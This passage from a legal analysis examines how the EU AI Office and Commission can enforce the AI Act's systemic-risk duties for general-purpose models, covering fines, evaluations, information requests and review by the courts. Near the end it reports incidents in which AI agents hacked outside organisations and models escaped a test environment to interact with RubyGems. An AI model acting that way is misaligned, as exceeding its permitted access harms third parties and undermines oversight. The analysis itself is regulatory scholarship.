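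Neither the Act nor the guidelines sets a percentage. *Deutsche Telekom* (C-280/08 P, 2010), a competition case, offers a rough comparison. The German regulator had approved Deutsche Telekom's prices, but the Commission found that the company had used them to squeeze out competitors. The Commission reduced the fine by 10%, to €12.6 million, because of the regulator's involvement, and the Court upheld its decision. The signatory in the example has no such approval for leaving out mental health, so even 10% might be generous.

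However, the Commission can't dismiss a signatory's efforts altogether. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that introducing a programme to comply with competition law did not entitle a company to a lower fine. Article 101 of the AI Act puts signatories in a better position. If the Commission ignored their commitments, they could ask the EU courts to correct the fine.

The EU courts have what the Act calls unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own. They could cancel a fine they found unfair to a careful signatory, even if the Commission had followed its guidelines. They could also increase the fine, which a company would have to consider before appealing.

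A provider that leaves a risk unassessed can't rely on the time limit for fines to protect it either. Under the rules on fining proceedings, the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct the period begins only when the conduct ends. The Commission treats risk assessment as a duty throughout a model's lifecycle. On that view, the five years would not begin for the company in the example while its chatbot remained on the market and the company had not assessed the risk to mental health.

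## How the AI Office could act on a risk outside the four

These defences matter only if the AI Office looks into a risk that a provider left out. Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, lets only the Commission supervise and enforce the rules for these models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers.

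### What each power depends on

The European Commission's website about the Act has the official wording of the main powers, in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. The table also covers monitoring and fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What the wording depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor providers | Compliance with the Act, including adherence to approved codes |
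| 90 | Follow up an alert from the Scientific Panel | Reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status |
| 91 | Request documents and information | Documentation under Articles 53 and 55, or information needed to assess compliance with the Act |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | Insufficient information about compliance, or a need to investigate systemic risks |
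| 93 | Request measures or make commitments binding | Compliance with Articles 53 and 54, or a systemic risk; no specific condition for restricting or recalling a model |
| 101 | Impose fines | Infringement of the Act, or failure to comply with the Commission's requests |

None of these provisions mentions the four specified systemic risks. Where a power depends on systemic risk, the Act's general definition in Article 3(65) applies. The AI Office can therefore investigate mass discrimination or harm to mental health in the same way as cyber offence, although the conditions may be harder to meet.

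The AI Office can monitor whether providers comply with the whole Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. It can check whether a signatory carried out the open process for identifying risks in Measure 2.1, but it can also look beyond the Code. Downstream providers have a right to lodge complaints, so a company that built a companionship app on a model could report that the model's developer had never studied user dependence. Members of the public have no such right concerning models, but they can use the European Commission's complaint tool for AI systems under the Office's supervision.

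According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the 2026 amendments gave the Office new powers to investigate AI systems whose provider also provides the underlying model. The chatbot in the mental health example is such a system, so the Office could also investigate whether it breaks the Act's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The Office would not need to show a systemic risk, but a provider does not break the ban merely by failing to study a harm.

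An alert from the Scientific Panel needs a simple majority of its members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 of the 60 would have to agree. The panel can send one without deciding what "specific to" means, because the condition for an alert refers to a risk at Union level and does not use the word "systemic". The risk must still be "concrete" and "identifiable", which could be hard to show if nobody has studied the harm. The European Commission's *Recital 163* gives investigations as an example of what may follow an alert, but the Commission doesn't have to start one.

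**Information requests** are the easiest way to find out about an omitted risk. The Office could ask a signatory for the list of candidate risks it compiled under Measure 2.1 and its reasons for rejecting any of them. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to disclose facts it knows, but not to give answers that admit an infringement. So the Office should be able to ask which risks a company considered, but not whether it broke Article 55.

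The Office must consult the AI Board before it conducts an evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes two triggers for an evaluation, insufficient information and an alert from the Scientific Panel. The AI Act's wording is a little wider. It lets the Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, so the Office can also investigate without one.

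Under the European Commission's detailed rules, access can include a model's source code, its weights and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This access suits tests for dangerous capabilities. For mental health, the best evidence may be how real people use the chatbot over several months, so the Office would probably also need to request usage data under Article 91, with safeguards for users' privacy.

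Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a company for breaching the Act or for failing to cooperate. Refusing access to a model, ignoring a requested measure and giving misleading information all carry the same maximum fine as a breach of the Act. A company that falsely claimed to have considered mental health could therefore be fined as much for the false claim as for the omission.

### Whether the Commission can order an assessment

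Under Article 93(1), the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, so these requests are close to orders. But the provision on requesting compliance doesn't mention Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks. The Commission can request that a provider write the copyright policy required by Article 53 or appoint the EU representative required by Article 54, but it has no express power to request that a provider assess a systemic risk.

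Nobody appears to have discussed this gap in print, and it could be deliberate. Articles 53 and 54 are in one section of the Act and Article 55 is in the next, so Parliament and Council may have wanted a separate procedure for systemic risk, in which the Commission evaluates the model before requesting mitigation. But it would be strange to make a copyright policy easier to enforce than an assessment of catastrophic risk. Recital 164 describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general. The legislators also confused Articles 54 and 55 in a recital to the 2026 amendments.

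The official text still had the gap on 27 July 2026. A court would probably apply the text as written, because ignoring a request can lead to a fine and EU law requires offences to be clearly defined. If so, the Commission has to get an assessment another way.

The AI Office's most direct substitute for the provider's own assessment is to evaluate the model under Article 92. The provider must give access, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. But the Commission has to organise the work, and the provider still hasn't done what Article 55 requires.

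The Commission can use an information request to learn what a company already knows. Such a request is a poor way to make the company run new tests, because *Orkem* concerns facts that the company knows. The Commission could also request under Article 93(1) that a company complete the technical documentation required by Article 53, which for models with systemic risk includes the provider's evaluation strategies and results. This too would give the Commission a better description of past tests but would not produce new ones.

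The power to restrict or withdraw a model is not tied to particular articles, so the Commission might request that a company keep a model off the market until the company has assessed a risk. That would be effective, but it would have to be proportionate. Withdrawing a chatbot used by tens of millions of people because of a missing study would be hard to justify without signs of serious harm.

In urgent cases, the Commission might order an assessment as an interim measure. Its rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They allow interim measures where there is a risk of serious damage to health and the evidence at first sight suggests an infringement. One example they give is keeping a model off the market, so a milder order to assess the risk should also be possible.

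A provider could challenge the legal basis for interim measures, though. The Act allows the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, but it does not mention interim measures for models. The provider could argue that the Commission used an implementing act to give itself a new power, which the Court's judgment in the EURES case forbids. In response, the Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), where the Court accepted that it could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation in force didn't provide for them.

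Finally, the Commission can find that a company infringed Article 55 and fine it. A company that still refused to assess the risk could be fined again for continuing the infringement. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but only in the passage on setting amounts, so it is doubtful that the Commission can impose them.

Most companies would probably agree to an assessment before any of this happened. Article 93 also allows a structured dialogue in which a company can offer to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The company could include a study of the risk in its offer, since it would need one to choose sensible mitigations. The Commission says it can reopen fining proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

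### Raising a new risk through Measure 2.1

For signatories, the Office can instead send information about the risk to one company or publish it for all of them, which is simpler and requires none of these powers. Signatories must take account of relevant information from the Office when they compile their list of candidate risks under Measure 2.1. They must also take account of relevant information they receive from the Scientific Panel and from other initiatives that the Office endorses for this purpose.

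Suppose the Office published a review of studies linking long conversations with chatbots to delusions, including evidence that more capable models made the problem worse. Every signatory would have to consider the review the next time it identified systemic risks, normally within six months for its most capable models. The company in the mental health example would struggle to claim it had considered the review if its list still left out mental health.

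To use this method, the Office needs people who can read research and write a clear summary, but it doesn't need a laboratory or access to any model. It could then check the next round of Model Reports and question companies that had ignored the subject.

A signatory only has to take information from the AI Office into account. It can put a risk on its list, analyse it and conclude that it isn't systemic. The Office would do better to send evidence than instructions. If it told companies to treat discrimination as a systemic risk without giving reasons, they would have little information to consider. They would still have to take the letter seriously as guidance, because they agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance.

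The Office also cannot use this clause to create a fifth specified systemic risk, which every signatory would have to assess. Adding one would require a revision of the Code, which signatories could decline to sign. This limit matters less in law than it seems, because Article 55 already requires an assessment if harm to mental health meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### A signatory that skipped the open process

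In the mental health example, the AI Office might notice that the company's Model Report discusses health only in connection with weapons. It could raise this in a dialogue with the company, then request its list of candidate risks and its records of key decisions. If the company answers truthfully that neither covers mental health, the AI Office will have proof of the omission from the company itself.

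The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act but not simply for departing from a voluntary code. To prove an infringement, it would still have to show that harm to mental health was a possible systemic risk and that a competent provider would have foreseen it. Foreseeability would be fairly easy to show, since the Code itself gives public mental health as an example. The Commission would not have to show that the chatbot had harmed anyone, because Article 55 covers "possible" risks.

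The difficult part is showing the link with high-impact capabilities. The Office could have evaluators simulate vulnerable users who talk to the company's model for several weeks, and repeat the conversations with an older model and a small one. Psychologists who did not know which model was which could rate how often each one encouraged delusions or dependence. If the company's model did this much more often, and its ability to hold a coherent, personal conversation explained the difference, the Commission would have good evidence on the wide reading of "specific to". On the narrow reading, it would also need to show that weaker models posed no comparable danger. If all three models encouraged delusions or dependence equally often, its case would be weak on either reading.

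The Commission might also bring the broader charge that the company tested only for risks it had already chosen, when Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to test models "with a view to identifying" systemic risks. The company could then be in breach even if the evidence on mental health proved inconclusive. A court might accept this, but it might also regard the narrow testing as harmless if the Commission couldn't identify any systemic risk the company had missed.

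The company will most likely agree to assess the risk once the Office asks about it. If it refuses, the Commission can evaluate the model and, if the results raise serious and substantiated concern, request mitigation. The Commission can also open fining proceedings, and relying on the Code would not give this company a good defence.

### A signatory that rejected the risk

A signatory that went through the whole process is harder to act against. Suppose a company put discrimination on its list, tested its model for bias, adopted the narrow reading of "specific to", concluded that the risk wasn't systemic, and explained all this in its Model Report. The Office couldn't say that the company had skipped an assessment at the identification stage, so it would have to show that the company's conclusion was wrong.

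The company may have made a mistake of fact. For instance, it may have tested the model only on job applications in English and found no more bias than in older models. The Office could repeat the tests in other EU languages, or let the model run a whole recruitment process as an agent. If the model proved much more biased than weaker models in these tests, the company's reason for rejecting the risk would no longer hold.

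If the company's facts are right, the dispute is about the law. The Commission would have to adopt the wide reading openly, which it hasn't done in its guidelines, and persuade the Court that the reading is correct. Publishing that reading first and letting signatories reconsider would be fairer than fining a careful company for its earlier decision.

The Commission could still get the question before a court without fining the company. After an evaluation, it could use Article 93(1)(b) to request that the company mitigate the discrimination. That power requires a concern about a "systemic risk", so the company could challenge the request on the grounds that discrimination isn't one. The Court would then have to interpret Article 3(65), and the company wouldn't have to risk a large fine to get an answer.

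Martino Lena argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. That is true of many decisions under the Code, such as what level of risk is acceptable, but less so here, because the Act defines systemic risk and the company can't replace that definition with its own.

### A non-signatory that copied the four risks

A company that never signed the Code might copy the list of four risks in Appendix 1.4, test its model thoroughly for them and assess no others. Because it hasn't signed, it would have to show the Commission alternative adequate means of compliance.

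The gap analysis that the Commission suggests would show that the company's method lacks the Code's search for other systemic risks, though the company might say that its method must be adequate because it covers the risks the Code's drafters considered most important.

To establish that the company should have assessed risks to mental health, the Commission would have to prove the same things as against the signatory that skipped the open process. It may also have an easier argument under Article 55(2), which requires that a provider that does not adhere to a code or comply with a standard "shall demonstrate" its alternative means of compliance. A company that can't explain how it looks for risks beyond the four has arguably breached this requirement, whether or not it missed a systemic risk. The company would reply that the provision only concerns evidence and doesn't create a separate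 duty. No court has decided this point. If the Commission is right, the argument would also work against a signatory that doesn't adhere to Measure 2.1.

The Office can't use the information clause in Measure 2.1 against this company, since the company never agreed to it. The Office would have to send a formal request or issue general guidance.

### What the courts could review

A provider can challenge a binding decision before the EU's General Court and can then appeal on points of law. It could challenge an order for access to its model, an interim measure or a fine. It would normally have to wait for the final decision before contesting preliminary findings, since the Court of Justice held in *IBM* (1981) that similar documents in competition cases are only preparatory. A decision stays in force during a challenge unless a judge suspends it.

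The courts could annul an information request that is too vague. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long request to a cement company because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what infringement it suspected. The Office should therefore explain why it needs the information, for example about mental health, to assess compliance with Article 55. It can be less specific at the start of an investigation than years later.

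Under Article 94, providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. If the matter is urgent, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

Judges would decide for themselves what "specific to" means. They would be more cautious about overruling the Commission on technical findings, such as whether simulated conversations are a good guide to how real users would react. But in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court held that judges must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the Commission's conclusions. An evaluation with a handful of simulated users and no comparison with weaker models could easily fail that test.

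The courts can change the amount of a fine, but they can only annul other flawed decisions, such as a request for mitigation. The Commission would then have to decide whether to write a better request.

Making the Office act would be much harder. The Act provides that the Commission "may" use each of these powers, so a mental health charity could hardly force it to investigate a company. A downstream provider is in a slightly better position, because if its complaint led to fining proceedings, the Commission would have to hear its views before closing them.

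### Enforcement since August 2026

So far, the Commission is only known to have used these powers to request information. The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission has not published the recipients' names. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

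The documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from other requests and requires providers to supply the information, so a company would be unwise to treat these requests as optional.

Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The questionnaires are not public. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said they mostly concerned safety and copyright, and describes them as a step before a possible formal investigation. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) lists three subjects: protecting models from security threats, allowing independent external testing, and monitoring models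 after release.

Companies' answers to the questions about testing and monitoring could reveal a risk outside the four. For example, a company that fully described its monitoring might have to mention reports of users in psychological distress. But nothing made public shows that the Office asked companies how they identify systemic risks or why they rejected any.

The two incidents that have attracted attention concern cyber offence and loss of control, which are among the four specified risks. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the article, the Office sent both companies information requests after finding the documents they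 had volunteered insufficient. The subjects were almost the same as in August, so the requests may not have been new.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and some of the models may not yet have been on the EU market. The Commission repeated to Soares its view that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is unclear whether it applies to unreleased models. This uncertainty would not arise in the mental health example, where the company had released its model.

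Soares also reported that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If a company can fail to report an incident like this, the Office is even less likely to hear about a gradual harm that no company is tracking.

The Commission has at least threatened to use its stronger powers. Asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

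The Office has few people for this work. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was gaining another 38. These figures may overlap, so they can't be added together. Even if all the new staff worked on models, a few dozen people would have to supervise more than 30 companies, some of which release several models a year.

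The Office can bring in outside evaluators, but it is still working out how to use them. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. Topics include what qualifications evaluators need, how much access they should have and which systemic risks the method suits. Long-term access could help evaluators assess risks to mental health, since they could study usage records and talk to the staff who handle complaints. But the call is for AI safety experts, and a study of dependence would also need psychologists. Under its rules, the Commission could recruit them through a separate call or buy their services.

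By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a request for mitigation, binding commitments or a fine over discrimination, mental health or any other risk outside the four. It may have raised such a risk privately, since its dialogues with providers are confidential.
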